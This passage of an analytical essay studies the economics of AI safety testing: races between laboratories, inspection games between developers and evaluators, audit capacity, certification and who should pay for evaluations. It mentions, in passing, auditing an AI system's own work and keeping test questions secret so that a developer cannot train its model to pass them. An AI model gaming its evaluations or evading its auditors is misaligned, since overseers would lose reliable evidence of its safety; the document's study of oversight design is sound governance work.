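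Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies a larger race, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of commercial leadership, but a catastrophe caused by any laboratory would destroy the prospects of all of them. In the main scenario, three competing laboratories finish the race in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the probability would fall to 4%.

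Gan's results give a rough idea of how much a race raises the safety benefit a laboratory needs before it accepts delay. Without the contest for leadership, a laboratory would accept another month of delay if it lowered the total hazard, a measure of accumulated risk that is not quite the same as probability, by 0.75 percentage points. In the race, it would need a reduction of 8.3 points, about 11 times as much. But Gan chose the strength of the contest so that laboratories would put half of their computing into research, so the 8.3-point figure follows from an assumption about how fast they race. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no contest strength produces that half share.

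The model doesn't include a decision to buy a test, but it suggests that one laboratory waiting for its test results would achieve much less than a rule making all of them wait, because rivals would slow down only partly. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. In the model, audits can reduce risk by improving safety work, but each laboratory still gains as much from going faster.

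In other models, racing also weakens safety incentives, but only under some conditions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, as summarised by Gan, two firms keep racing indefinitely when the risk of disaster is low, but not when it is high. Experimental evidence is limited. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to a player's position in the race and the opponent's behaviour, but the races were short, the findings came from exploratory analyses, and the risk fell only on the player who took it.

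### Customers who cannot read the certificate

The models so far assume that every customer understands what a certificate means. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) studies two competing firms when only some users understand it. Each firm can offer a basic AI model or a more reliable one, which is slower, costs more to run, and requires a one-off investment. A firm with the reliable model can buy truthful certification, and more intensive certification helps more users recognise the model's quality. The other users see only price and speed.

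Suppose reliability is worth 30 to every user, the slower speed makes the model worth 2 less to them, and the reliable model costs 4 more per user to run. If 20% of users understand certificates and nothing can raise that share, users value the extra reliability at only 0.2 × 30 = 6 on average when they choose. The slower speed and higher running cost cancel this out, so neither firm will invest in reliability. If one firm did, it would serve half the market, and society would gain 30 − 2 − 4 = 24 for each of its users, or 12 per user across the whole market, before subtracting the cost of the investment. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap.

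They attribute the trap to limited understanding, but their formulas imply that firms would invest too little even if everybody understood. Suppose no user would pay more than 10 extra to stay with a favourite firm. With full understanding, a firm would invest up to 11.2 per user in the market, while society would gain 20. The rival cuts its price to keep customers, so part of the benefit goes to users rather than the investing firm. Clearer certificates would help, but some worthwhile investments would still not happen.

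Zhang and colleagues note that their model does not involve unravelling, because users draw no conclusions from a missing certificate, but the same difficulty would affect the running example. If only a fifth of customers understand certificates and the rest always put the chance of safety at 0.6, the value of a secret test to the ordinary developer falls from 12 to 2.4 when nobody else tests, and from 30 to 6 when everyone else does. At a cost of 10, the developer would no longer test in either case.

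Gan's paper, like that of Guerreiro and colleagues, is theoretical. Neither measures the size of the gap for real AI companies, and Gan's figures describe an illustrative scenario.

### If the estimates are wrong by a factor of ten

Estimates of G and H are much less certain than estimates of what a laboratory will charge. The table shows what happens in the approval version when either H or the odds that the model is safe changes by a factor of ten. For the table, we assume that nobody tests a model the regulator would approve untested.

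| Assumption | Value to society, p = 0.6 | Most the developer would pay | Value to society, p = 0.9 | Most the developer would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 60 | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| H = 40 | 16 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| H = 4,000 | 60 | 30 | 90 | 45 |
| Odds of safety ten times higher | 25 | 0 | 4.4 | 0 |
| Odds of safety ten times lower | 13 | 6.5 | 47 | 24 |

A test that costs 10 is worth buying for the ordinary developer's model in every row, so an outsider can decide that it is worthwhile without a precise figure for H. The developer itself would buy it in only two rows. Raising H from 400 to 4,000 doesn't change the test's value, because the regulator would block the untested model at either figure.

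For the trusted developer, the test costs more than it is worth if H is estimated at 40. If the estimate is 4,000, b rises to about 0.98, so the regulator should no longer approve the model untested, and the developer becomes willing to pay 45.

When H is this uncertain, a middle estimate can be misleading. Suppose H is equally likely to be 40, 400 or 4,000, and the test shows only whether the model is safe. The average harm is 1,480, so society would lose 58 on average if the trusted developer's model were released untested. Without a test, the regulator should therefore block it, which makes a perfect test worth 90. Using the middle estimate of 400 would value the test at only 40. Averaging the test's values at the three levels of harm gives about 45, which is also too low because it assumes that the regulator will know H when it decides.

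## Working out when an outside evaluator should pay to check

Suppose an outside evaluator can inspect a model perfectly at a cost of k = 10. An evaluator that cares about everyone's gains and losses should inspect whenever k is at most the test's value to society. That value is 60 for the ordinary developer's model and 40 for the trusted developer's, so both are worth inspecting.

An evaluator that bears only part of the harm inspects less. If it counts the whole benefit of a release but only a tenth of the harm, an inspection is worth 16 to it for the ordinary developer's model and 4 for the trusted developer's. When an inspection costs 10, it therefore checks only the ordinary developer's model. If the cost k rose to 20, it would release that model unchecked too, and society would lose 100 on average.

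### Checking only when proof is missing

An evaluator doesn't have to inspect everyone. In 1979 Robert Townsend introduced the original model of costly state verification, in which a lender can find out how a borrower's project turned out only by paying for an audit. Suppose a project costs 40 and returns either 20 or 100, with equal probability, and an audit costs 10. If the lender never audits, the borrower will always report 20, but auditing every time means spending 10 on each project.

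The best contract in Townsend's model is ordinary debt. Here the borrower promises to repay 70, and the lender audits only if the borrower doesn't pay, then takes everything the borrower has. The lender gets 70 half the time and 20 minus the audit cost of 10 the other half, which averages 40 and covers the loan. A borrower with 100 gains nothing by claiming to have 20, because the lender would audit and take all 100. The lender audits only half the projects, so it spends 5 on audits on average.

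A regulator could treat certificates the same way, releasing certified models without a further check and inspecting the rest. But if inspection is free for the developer, a safe developer can save the 10 a certificate costs and wait to be inspected. Townsend's borrower has no such incentive, because defaulting costs it the 30 it would otherwise have kept. To keep safe developers buying certificates, the evaluator would have to make inspection cost them at least 10, in fees or delay.

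The lender also has to keep its promise to audit. If only borrowers with 20 default, the lender already knows that a defaulter has 20, so it would rather take the 20 and save the cost of the audit. But once borrowers expect the lender to skip the audit, those with 100 will default as well.

### When the evaluator decides case by case

The same difficulty arises when developers can choose how safe their models are. Suppose a developer can make its model safe by spending s = 5 on safety work (s now stands for this cost, not for a belief). If it skips the work, the model is unsafe. The evaluator cannot see whether the developer did the work, and decides whether to pay 10 to inspect the model. It blocks any model it finds unsafe, and may also impose a fine F. It releases models that it doesn't inspect.

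| | Evaluator inspects | Evaluator doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer does the work | Developer earns 45, evaluator spends 10 | Developer earns 45, evaluator spends nothing |
| Developer skips the work | Developer loses F, evaluator spends 10 | Developer earns 50, society loses 400 |

If every developer does the work, inspections waste money, so the evaluator stops. Developers then save 5 by skipping the work, which makes inspections worthwhile again. So the only equilibrium is mixed, with some developers skipping the work and the evaluator inspecting some models.

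The evaluator is indifferent when an inspection prevents as much harm on average as it costs. This happens when the share of unsafe models is k/H = 10/400, or 2.5%. Developers are indifferent when the 5 they save by skipping the work equals the expected loss from being caught, which is the inspection rate times V + F. With no fine, the inspection rate is

s/(V + F) = 5/50 = 10%.

Out of 1,000 models, 25 are unsafe. The evaluator inspects 100 and catches 2.5 of the unsafe ones on average, so 22.5 get through. Those 22.5 do 9,000 of harm and the inspections cost 1,000, for a total of 10,000, or 10 per model. Inspecting all 1,000 models would cost the same, so the evaluator saves nothing by choosing case by case.

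If the regulator now introduces a fine of 50, developers are indifferent between doing the work and skipping it at an inspection rate of 5/100, or 5%. The share of unsafe models stays at 2.5%, because it depends only on the evaluator's costs and benefits. If fewer developers skipped the work, the evaluator would stop inspecting, and developers would again gain by skipping it. The fine halves the number of inspections, so slightly more unsafe models get through, 23.75 in 1,000 instead of 22.5.

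Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, trace this result to the political scientist George Tsebelis, who used it to illustrate a common error. The police choose how often to check for speeding based on how many people speed, but drivers and lawmakers tend to treat the chance of being caught as independent of anyone's choices, like the chance of rain.

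Reducing cheating in this equilibrium requires changing the evaluator's incentives. Halving the cost of an inspection halves the share of unsafe models, to 1.25%. If the evaluator counts only a tenth of the harm, the share rises to 10/40, or 25%, the point at which the evaluator is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. It still inspects 10% of models, because that rate depends on the developers' payoffs, so of every 1,000 models, 225 are unsafe and go undetected.

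Fines probably deter more offending in practice than this equilibrium implies. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies the inspection game to an AI system and an auditor of its work, cites laboratory experiments on the paradox of penalties. In those experiments, heavier punishment reduced inspections, as the theory predicts, but it also reduced offending more than the theory predicts.

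Ishikawa and Fontanari get a similar result by simulation. Their citizens and inspectors copy others who did better instead of calculating an equilibrium. In very large populations, crime and inspection rise and fall in cycles around the equilibrium. In small ones, chance eventually leads everybody to behave the same way. Crime is likely to die out when penalties are high or barely above the gain from crime, and least likely to when they are intermediate. If inspectors are extremely rare compared with citizens, the size of the penalty stops mattering.

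These simulations may overstate how long the success would last. In them, people only copy each other, so nobody can return to crime once the last criminal has stopped. A real developer could think of skipping safety work without seeing a competitor do it.

Safety work and inspections also come in degrees. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models this for machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained AI model. The operator chooses how completely to remove it, and the auditor chooses how intensively to inspect. The paper assumes the auditor knows the model's relevant characteristics, perhaps from a registry under the EU's AI Act. An evaluator facing a new kind of model would know less, and could easily inspect too much or too little.

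### Announcing an inspection rate in advance

The outcome is much better if the evaluator can commit to an inspection rate before developers decide whether to do the safety work. Suppose it promises to inspect a random 11% of models. A developer that skips the work then expects 0.89 × 50 = 44.5, which is less than the 45 it earns by doing it. Every developer therefore does the work, and no unsafe models get through. The inspections cost 1.1 per model, compared with 10 for inspections and harm together without the promise.

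A fine now also saves money. With a fine of 50, an inspection rate of 6% is enough, and the cost falls to 0.6 per model. Without a fine, if inspections miss 30% of unsafe models, the rate has to rise above 14%, because developers respond to the chance of being caught.

In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) use the term "leadership" for an inspector committing to a procedure and announcing it in advance. This can work even when inspections sometimes raise false alarms. Avenhaus and Okada (1992) argue in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* that, under reasonable assumptions, the inspected party will obey the rules if the inspector announces its procedure first.

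The promise is hard to keep because its success makes inspections look wasteful. At a rate of 11%, the evaluator would spend 1,100 on inspecting 110 of 1,000 models and find nothing wrong, so anyone looking for savings would propose cancelling the programme. A legal duty to inspect would help, as would a public lottery to choose the models. Outsiders can easily check that an evaluator has inspected 110 models in 1,000, but if developers release only ten models a year, outsiders could not tell for years whether the evaluator was keeping to its rate.

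Von Stengel studies games in which an inspector has to spread a limited number of inspections over a longer period. He shows that an inspector who commits to a strategy can induce legal behaviour as long as inspections remain. An evaluator with a fixed budget for three inspections a year would therefore lose its influence after the third, if developers knew how many it had used.

A rate of 11% is enough only because the developer can make its model safe for 5. Suppose the model is already unsafe and cannot be repaired. The developer would earn nothing by withdrawing it, so to deter submission the evaluator has to make the expected gain from submitting it zero or less. That requires an inspection rate of at least V/(V + F), which is 100% without a fine. Lowering it to 10% would take a fine of 450, nine times what the developer earns from the release. If the developer could repair the model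 for 20, the necessary rate without a fine would be 40%.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study a problem of this second kind. A principal, such as a benefits agency, announces and commits to how often it will audit each type of claim. Applicants cannot change their true circumstances but can lie about them. Those with the most to gain from lying do so, and the rest tell the truth. Das and colleagues prove that a heavier penalty or a cheaper audit can only help the principal, which is not true in the game where the principal cannot commit to audit rates in advance.

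They also assume that when several equilibria are possible, applicants settle on the one that is worst for the principal. In one of their examples, a low type gets 1 from a truthful claim and 2 from a false one, and the penalty for a false claim is 4. Auditing a quarter of the high claims makes low types indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and in the worst case they all lie. Any higher rate stops them, so there is no best rate, because a rate slightly closer to 25% is always better. An AI evaluator should similarly set its rate somewhat above the 10% at which developers are indifferent.

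Das and colleagues find that the principal gains nothing by waiting to see the pattern of claims before setting its audit rates. But they assume that no single applicant can noticeably change that pattern. That assumption is reasonable for a benefits agency, but probably not for an evaluator dealing with a handful of large AI companies.

Commitment also has a drawback when an evaluator can respond to violations as they appear. Leshem and Tabbach's *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games* compares an enforcer that commits first with one that waits and adjusts its effort to the violations that occur, in cases where enforcement can repair the harm. If an AI model runs only on the developer's computers, an evaluator might be able to wait for signs of trouble and then have the model withdrawn. Waiting would be a poor choice if users could download the model, or if a single failure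 could do most of the damage.

### When inspections stop happening

An evaluator may intend to inspect but lack the staff or access to do it. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) models a firm and an inspector who deal with each other repeatedly. The inspector either functions normally or is short of capacity, and the firm doesn't know which. A functioning inspector can make an audit more likely by putting in more effort, but even its greatest effort sometimes produces no audit. The firm may be committed to obeying the rules, or may obey them only when doing so is in its interest. If an audit uncovers a violation, the relationship ends.

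In Lukyanov's numerical example, a constrained inspector audits the firm in 2% of periods, and a functioning inspector does so in 80% if it tries its hardest. The firm initially thinks the two types are equally likely, so it puts the probability of an audit at 41%. It gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 4 from a detected one, and an audit detects 90% of violations. If the firm ignored the future, it would obey the rules whenever it thought the probability of an audit was at least 22%.

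Suppose the first period passes without an audit. This is much more likely with a constrained inspector, so the firm now thinks there is an 83% chance that its inspector is constrained. Even if a functioning inspector would make every effort, the firm sees only a 15% chance of an audit in the next period. A firm that ignored the future would start to violate. Lukyanov calls this a capacity trap, where a functioning inspector tries as hard as it can but the firm expects too few audits to be deterred.

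Firms that care about the future have more to lose, because a detected violation also ends their later earnings. Lukyanov proves that a long enough run of missed audits makes even these firms violate. The proof requires a run of 61 if the players value the next period half as much as the present one, and 9,892 if they value it 99% as much, though a firm might start violating after far fewer.

A clean audit has the opposite effect. If one took place after the first missed audit, the firm's estimate of the next period's audit probability would rise from 15% to about 71%. An evaluator should therefore publish the inspections that find nothing wrong. If it announces only violations, other developers can't distinguish a year of clean inspections from a year with no inspections.

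Lukyanov also compares inspectors with the same average capacity. Suppose the constrained inspector could audit in 10% of periods instead of 2%, and the functioning one in 72% instead of 80%. The firm would still initially expect a 41% chance of an audit. After one missed audit, this would fall to 25% instead of 15%, which is still enough to deter the firm that ignores the future. A funder might therefore do better to guarantee an evaluator a minimum number of inspections than to pay for more in good years. Lukyanov notes that whether the two cost the same is a separate question.

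The result depends on a constrained inspector always auditing less often than a functioning one, even one that makes little effort. If their audit rates overlapped, a missed audit might mean only that a functioning inspector had made little effort. The assumption that a finding ends the relationship also fits a one-time ban better than routine fines, which a large developer could pay before carrying on.

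### Audits and signals as substitutes

When receivers can check cheaply, senders have less reason to prove their quality. *Signaling versus Auditing* (Bester, Lang and Li, 2021) adds audits to Spence's model of education. After a worker applies for a job, the firm can pay to learn the worker's productivity before deciding whether to hire. Firms compete for workers and cannot commit to audits in advance.

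In Spence's example, workers produce either 1 or 2, and the more productive ones can stand out without audits by spending 0.5 on education, which leaves them with 1.5. A firm that can audit does so only if it is unsure enough about its applicants. If μ is the share of productive workers among them, an audit must cost no more than μ(1 − μ) times the difference in productivity, which is 1 here. If an audit costs 0.16, firms are willing to audit when μ is between 20% and 80%. If it costs more than 0.25, they never audit, and the productive workers go back to spending on education.

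When an audit costs 0.16, some workers of both types apply for the same job without education. Productive workers make up exactly 80% of these applicants, which leaves firms indifferent between auditing and not auditing, so they audit only some of them. The wage is 1.8, which productive workers prefer to the 1.5 they would keep after paying for education. There has to be some pooling because firms would learn nothing from an audit if education revealed every worker's type. Some cheating survives in the inspection game for the same reason.

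The rest of the outcome depends on how common the less productive workers are. Suppose a rejected applicant takes a job at a wage of 1 but loses 0.2 because of the delay.

- If 40% of workers are less productive, nobody buys education. About 38% of the less productive workers apply for the higher wage, and the others settle for 1. Firms audit 80% of applicants for the higher wage.
- If only 10% are less productive, all of them apply for the wage of 1.8. But there are too many productive workers for firms to bother with audits, so 56% of the productive ones buy a little education, at a cost of 0.2, and earn 2. Firms audit 20% of the applicants without education and none of those with it.

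Signals therefore appear alongside audits only when less productive workers are rare, which in this example means below 20%. In the second case, the less productive workers also gain. They expect 1.6, rather than the 1 they would expect if firms couldn't audit, because so many productive workers apply for the same job.

Bester and colleagues need a stronger refinement than the Intuitive Criterion to rule out other outcomes. Under the Intuitive Criterion alone, productive workers might keep paying 0.5 for education even if audits were almost free. Stahl and Strausz use the same stronger refinement to compare certification bought by buyers with certification bought by sellers.

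We can adapt the calculation to AI customers who value a safe model at 50 and an unsafe one at nothing, and who can inspect before they buy. If an inspection costs 10, uncertified models at the higher price sell for 36.2, and customers are indifferent between inspecting and buying without inspection when 72% of those models are safe. A safe developer without a certificate therefore gets 13.8 less than its model is worth to customers. This loss exceeds 10 because customers also spend money inspecting unsafe models, which they recover through a lower price for all models sold at that price. The developer would prefer a certificate that cost 10, but if certificates cost 30, it would leave the checking to its customers.

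This goes further than Bester and colleagues, since the workers in their model cannot buy a certificate. It also assumes that customers can inspect as well as a laboratory can. A large company might inspect nearly as well for the tasks it cares about, but few customers could check whether a model would help somebody build a weapon.

### Users and commentators who check developers

In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) study users who deal with the same AI developer many times and pay for each check. They define trust as checking less often. Some users in their model always adopt the technology and never check, some never adopt it, and some check every time and leave if the developer behaves badly. Others start by checking every time but check only occasionally after several good results, or give up almost entirely after several bad ones. Developers choose between safe AI,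 which costs more, and unsafe AI, which may bring a penalty. Users and developers both copy whatever has worked well for others.

Suppose a developer earns 50 per user per round, safety costs 5 of that, and there are ten rounds and no penalties. A safe developer earns 45 per round from each user. An unsafe one earns 50 per round from each user who never checks, but users who check leave after the first round, so each brings in an average of only 5 per round. Being safe is therefore more profitable if more than about 11% of users check. But, as in the inspection game, users have no reason to check if developers are safe. Those who check do worse than those who don't, so checking declines until being unsafe is more profitable again.

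Bashir and colleagues find three possible long-run outcomes: developers make unsafe AI and users reject it, developers make unsafe AI and users widely adopt it anyway, or developers make safe AI and users widely adopt it. The third outcome requires a penalty larger than the cost of safety, and checks cheap enough for users to make at least occasionally. A penalty alone may not be enough, because a developer with no users can make unsafe AI and avoid both the penalty and the cost of safety. Occasional checks can be much cheaper than constant ones. Over ten rounds, a user who checks the first three and, on average, one in ten of the rest pays for 3.7 checks instead of ten.

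The results were similar when Bashir and colleagues let the players learn from their own experience instead of copying others. But the regulator is not a player in this model. Unsafe developers are penalised automatically, so nobody has to decide whether enforcing the penalty is worth the money. The user who adopts the system also bears the harm, and so has a reason to check. Users have much less reason to pay for checks on dangers to other people, which are a large part of H in the running example.

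Commentators could check AI systems on behalf of many users. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, model journalists and other opinion leaders who can pay to investigate an AI system before recommending it. Those who don't investigate guess, and are wrong with some probability. Commentators gain reputation from correct recommendations and lose it from wrong ones. Users either follow the recommendations or never adopt AI. Developers choose whether to be safe, and regulators choose whether to enforce the rules.

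In the model, a commentator with an audience investigates if the cost is less than the probability that a guess would be wrong, times the difference between the rewards for being right and wrong. Suppose an investigation costs 10, a correct recommendation earns 20 and a wrong one loses 20. If guesses are wrong half the time, investigating gains the commentator an average of 20 before costs, so the commentator investigates. If guesses are wrong only a fifth of the time, it gains 8, so the commentator guesses. Commentators, like the evaluator in the inspection game, therefore have little reason to investigate developers whose models are nearly always safe.

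Balabanova and colleagues also consider commentators who investigate the regulator instead of developers. This protects users less directly. After hearing that the regulator is effective, users may still adopt an unsafe system, and the regulator punishes its developer only afterwards. They may also reject a safe system because they hear that the regulator is ineffective. Balabanova and colleagues conclude that the media can act as "soft" regulation where formal regulation is missing, provided that good commentary is affordable and well rewarded.

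The evidence for this comes from evolutionary simulations and from games played by language models. In the games, four copies of GPT-4o or Mistral Large played a user, a commentator, a developer and a regulator for a single round, without communicating. Nobody can build a reputation in one round, and the choices of two older language models are weak evidence about how companies and newspapers behave. The simulations show which strategies spread under assumed payoffs, and nobody has estimated those payoffs from real AI markets.

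Commentators' rewards also depend on the public finding out who was right. The public may find out quickly if a coding assistant is unreliable. But if a commentator warns that a model could help with a biological attack and no attack follows, the public may never learn whether the warning was correct.

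## Deciding whether the developer or the outsider should pay

One party can order a safety test, another can pay for it and a third can choose the evaluator. For example, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority can order an expert review of a financial firm. The firm always pays, but either the firm or the regulator may appoint the reviewer. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) treat this as a possible model for AI in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. From 2028, an Illinois law will require the largest AI developers to hire independent auditors every year, so the state orders the audit, but the developer pays and chooses the auditor.

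AI developers mostly make all three decisions themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced 519 evaluations in 75 of the reports that developers publish with their models, and found that 68% were internal. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, though nobody was forcing it to, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but has said that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

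Who orders a test affects what people can infer when no test is run, and who pays affects whether a worthwhile test is run at all. The choice of evaluator mainly affects whether the result is honest, which is a bigger worry when the developer pays.

### Why a seller's test tells buyers more

In *Certification and Market Transparency*, Stahl and Strausz (2017) make the best-known argument for letting the seller order the test. They compare two markets that differ only in whether the seller or the buyer can buy a certificate. The seller knows the product's quality, but the buyer doesn't. A single certifier can reveal the quality without error and sets its own price.

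Suppose 40% of sellers have a good product, which is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 55 to make. The other 60% have a poor one, which is worth 20 and costs nothing to make. The average product is worth 52, so without certificates the good sellers could not cover their costs and would leave the market. A test costs the certifier 10.

If sellers order the test, the seller of a good product will pay up to 45 for a certificate, because it can then sell the product for 100. Sellers of poor products never order one, so buyers offer 20 for anything uncertified, and all 100 products are sold. The certifier runs only 40 tests, but buyers know the quality of all 100 products because the 60 without certificates must be poor.

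If buyers order the test, they can't infer anything about a product's quality from the fact that it is untested. Sellers of good products ask a high price, some sellers of poor products ask the same price, and buyers test some of the products to catch the poor ones. This is an inspection game, so there is always some cheating, and how much depends on the price of the test.

| For every 100 sellers | Sellers order | Buyers order, test sold at cost | Buyers order, certifier sets the price |
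|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a test | 45 | 10 | 20 |
| Poor sellers asking the high price | 0 | 7 | 40 |
| Tests | 40 | 36 | 53 |
| Products left unsold | 0 | 5 | 27 |
| Certifier's profit | 1,400 | 0 | 533 |
| Total gain from trade, less the cost of tests | 2,600 | 2,531 | 1,933 |

The last column shows why a certifier paid by buyers gains from keeping the market opaque. Buyers want a test most when they are least sure what they are buying. When a test costs 20, half the products offered at the high price are poor, so buyers are as uncertain as they can be. The certifier could nearly eliminate the cheating by charging 10, but it would then make no profit.

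Society and the certifier both do better when sellers order certification, with the certifier earning 1,400 instead of 533. Stahl and Strausz conclude that regulators needn't impose this arrangement, because certifiers will choose it anyway. In an earlier version of the paper, *Who Should Pay for Certification?* (2010), they state the general principle that the better-informed party should initiate certification. In a survey of German carmakers' parts purchases, suppliers requested about 80% of the tests.

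But most of society's loss in this example comes from the certifier's pricing, since buyers' tests sold at cost do almost as well as sellers' tests. Stahl and Strausz prove that buyers' tests do better if a subsidy brings their price far enough below cost, which here means below about 6.1. As the price approaches zero, almost no poor seller cheats, and buyers need only 32 tests to deter cheating, compared with 40 when sellers order the tests. They use this result to defend consumer organisations such as Germany's Stiftung Warentest, which sells its test results to the public and receives a government subsidy.

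The argument assumes that the seller knows the product's quality, that the certifier is honest, and that the product affects only the buyer and the seller. In a summary of *Who Should Pay for Certification?*, Stahl and Strausz (2011) say that the result also holds when tests are sometimes wrong, but the certifier must still be honest. After the 2008 financial crisis, many people wanted investors rather than issuers to pay for credit ratings. Stahl and Strausz think this change would be justified only if issuers' payments corrupted ratings significantly more than investors' payments would.

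An honest certifier can still put too little effort into a test. *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?* (Kashyap and Kovrijnykh, 2016) studies a rating agency whose effort nobody can observe. The agency makes larger errors when the firm orders the rating than when investors do, and in both cases the errors are larger than is best for society. Investors, however, order too many ratings. In an earlier version, Kovrijnykh and Kashyap (2013) found that which side should order depends on what people believe about the project beforehand. So the case for letting the better-informed side order is weaker if the quality of the test depends on effort that nobody sees.

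### How much the developer's knowledge saves

In the running example, a developer that knows its model is unsafe won't order a perfect test. If a regulator requires certificates, only the 60 safe models in 100 are tested, and the average cost is 0.6 × 10 = 6 per model. An outsider who checks every model spends 10 per model. The saving is smaller for the trusted developer, because 90 models in 100 are safe and the average cost is 9.

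If developers don't know whether their models are safe, they have no reason to hold back the unsafe ones. Every model then needs a test, and the cost is 10 whoever orders it.

Developers who only partly know whether their models would pass may hold back models that society would like to test. Suppose a developer privately puts its chance of passing at r. It will order the test if its expected gain, 50r, is more than the test's cost of 10, so r must be above 20%. Society gains 100 from each safe model released, so it wants the test whenever r is above 10%. A developer that puts its chance at 15% won't order the test, and society loses an expected net gain of 15 − 10 = 5.

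The saving also depends on the outsider having to check every model. If developers can make their models safe cheaply and the outsider can commit to random inspections, inspecting at the earlier rate of 11% costs only 1.1 per model, much less than 6. But random inspections don't work for models that are already unsafe and can't be repaired.

An outsider can also pay for the test but let the developer decide whether to order it. With a perfect test, this preserves most of the saving, because an unsafe developer gains nothing from a free test. But if the test passes 30% of unsafe models, an unsafe developer expects to gain 15 from a free attempt. Like the earlier charge for failure, a deposit that the developer loses if its model fails would deter it, but the deposit would have to be about 22 instead of 8 because the developer no longer pays for the test.

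### When the harm falls on other people

Stahl and Strausz leave out harm to third parties, which customers and developers have little reason to pay to prevent. In the running example, if the regulator approves the trusted developer's untested models, the developer won't pay anything for a test worth 40 to society.

This is a reason for the regulator to order the test, but not necessarily to pay for it. If the regulator stops approving untested models, the trusted developer will pay up to 45. Kalkar and colleagues want companies to pay because companies profit from the products and know more about the risks. They compare this with the fees that pharmaceutical companies have paid since 1992 towards the US Food and Drug Administration's review of new drugs.

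Charging the developer also discourages wasteful requests. Suppose a small update to a model is worth 5 to the developer and to society, and testing it costs 10. If someone else pays, the developer will ask for the test anyway.

Sometimes the developer won't pay enough. If a test costs 40 and is worth 60 to society, the ordinary developer that doesn't know its risk will still pay at most 30. An outsider needs to cover only a little more than 10 to make the test happen, and paying the whole 40 would achieve no more.

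Even if the outsider pays the laboratory's whole bill, the developer may refuse the test, because most of the developer's cost in the earlier breakdown came from delay. An uninformed developer that gains nothing from a visible test would still lose 8.6 by agreeing to one.

Testing earlier might reduce that loss. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, wants outsiders to examine the training process as well as the finished model. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Apollo expects the cost to be manageable because the work would run alongside training and would not delay a release. Outside funding could then cover most of the remaining cost, though the developer would have to reveal much more.

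### When each customer waits for another to pay

So far we have assumed one receiver. If there are several, each would like somebody else to buy the test. Suppose ten large customers would each gain 20 from knowing whether a model is safe, and all will see the result no matter who pays. One test costs 10 and brings total benefits of 200. Any customer would buy the test if it were sure that nobody else would.

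One customer might always pay, perhaps because the others expect it to. If none of them stands out, the natural equilibrium is mixed. A customer that pays is left with 20 − 10 = 10. One that waits gets 20 if somebody else pays and nothing otherwise, so it is indifferent when there is a 50% chance that at least one of the other nine pays. This happens when each customer pays with a probability of about 7%. The chance that nobody pays is then 46%, compared with 25% if there were only two customers. Adding customers therefore makes the test less likely to happen, even though it increases the test's total value.

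If a test costs $10 million and each customer gains less than that from it, none will pay for it alone, however many customers there are. The public is an extreme case. A test worth $1 to each of 40 million people is worth $40 million to society, but none of them will pay $10 million for it.

Keeping results private would stop customers from relying on each other, but then all ten might buy the same test, at a total cost of 100. A developer can solve both problems by buying one certificate and showing it to everybody. Stahl and Strausz count this as a further advantage of seller certification if buyers are likely to share their results. They cite a suggestion that photocopiers helped push rating agencies in the 1970s to charge issuers instead of investors, because investors could easily copy a report somebody else had bought.

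Customers could also pay jointly, perhaps through an industry association. Each of the ten would contribute 1 and gain 20. But each would do better by not contributing if the others paid anyway, so the association would need to withhold the results from non-members or make contributions compulsory.

### Cheaper tests and secret models

A difference in testing costs may matter more than who is better informed. When developers know their risk, having the outsider test saves money only if checking a model costs the outsider less than 6 for the ordinary developer's models, or less than 9 for the trusted developer's. When developers don't know their risk, the side with the lower cost should run the test.

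Developers have the computers, the staff who built the model and all the records. An outside organisation can use its expertise at several companies, but it may have to buy things that a developer can do without. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes a tester who wanted to find out whether models could exploit serious unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so buying 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran the test. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) weighs companies' conflicts of interest against the information and skill that evaluations require, and proposes different arrangements for different kinds of evaluation.

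Secrecy limits what an outsider can check, however much they pay. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, it has started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its conclusions. A developer might give one or two trusted organisations this kind of access, but not a hundred, so it is impractical for every customer to inspect the model separately.

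Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that saw them could train its model to answer them. MINT Research describes a trial in August 2026 in which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a sealed part of Google's computers. This setup prevented Google from reading the questions and AVERI from copying the model. The encryption added less than 5% to the computing cost, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review. But AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services helped to confirm that the system was sealed.

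AVERI took no payment for this work. It gave Google a confidential report, and neither published a safety score, so the public learned that such a test is possible but not how safe the model was. A funder that wants outsiders to act on the evidence has to agree in advance what the evaluator may publish.

### Public institutes, levies and donations

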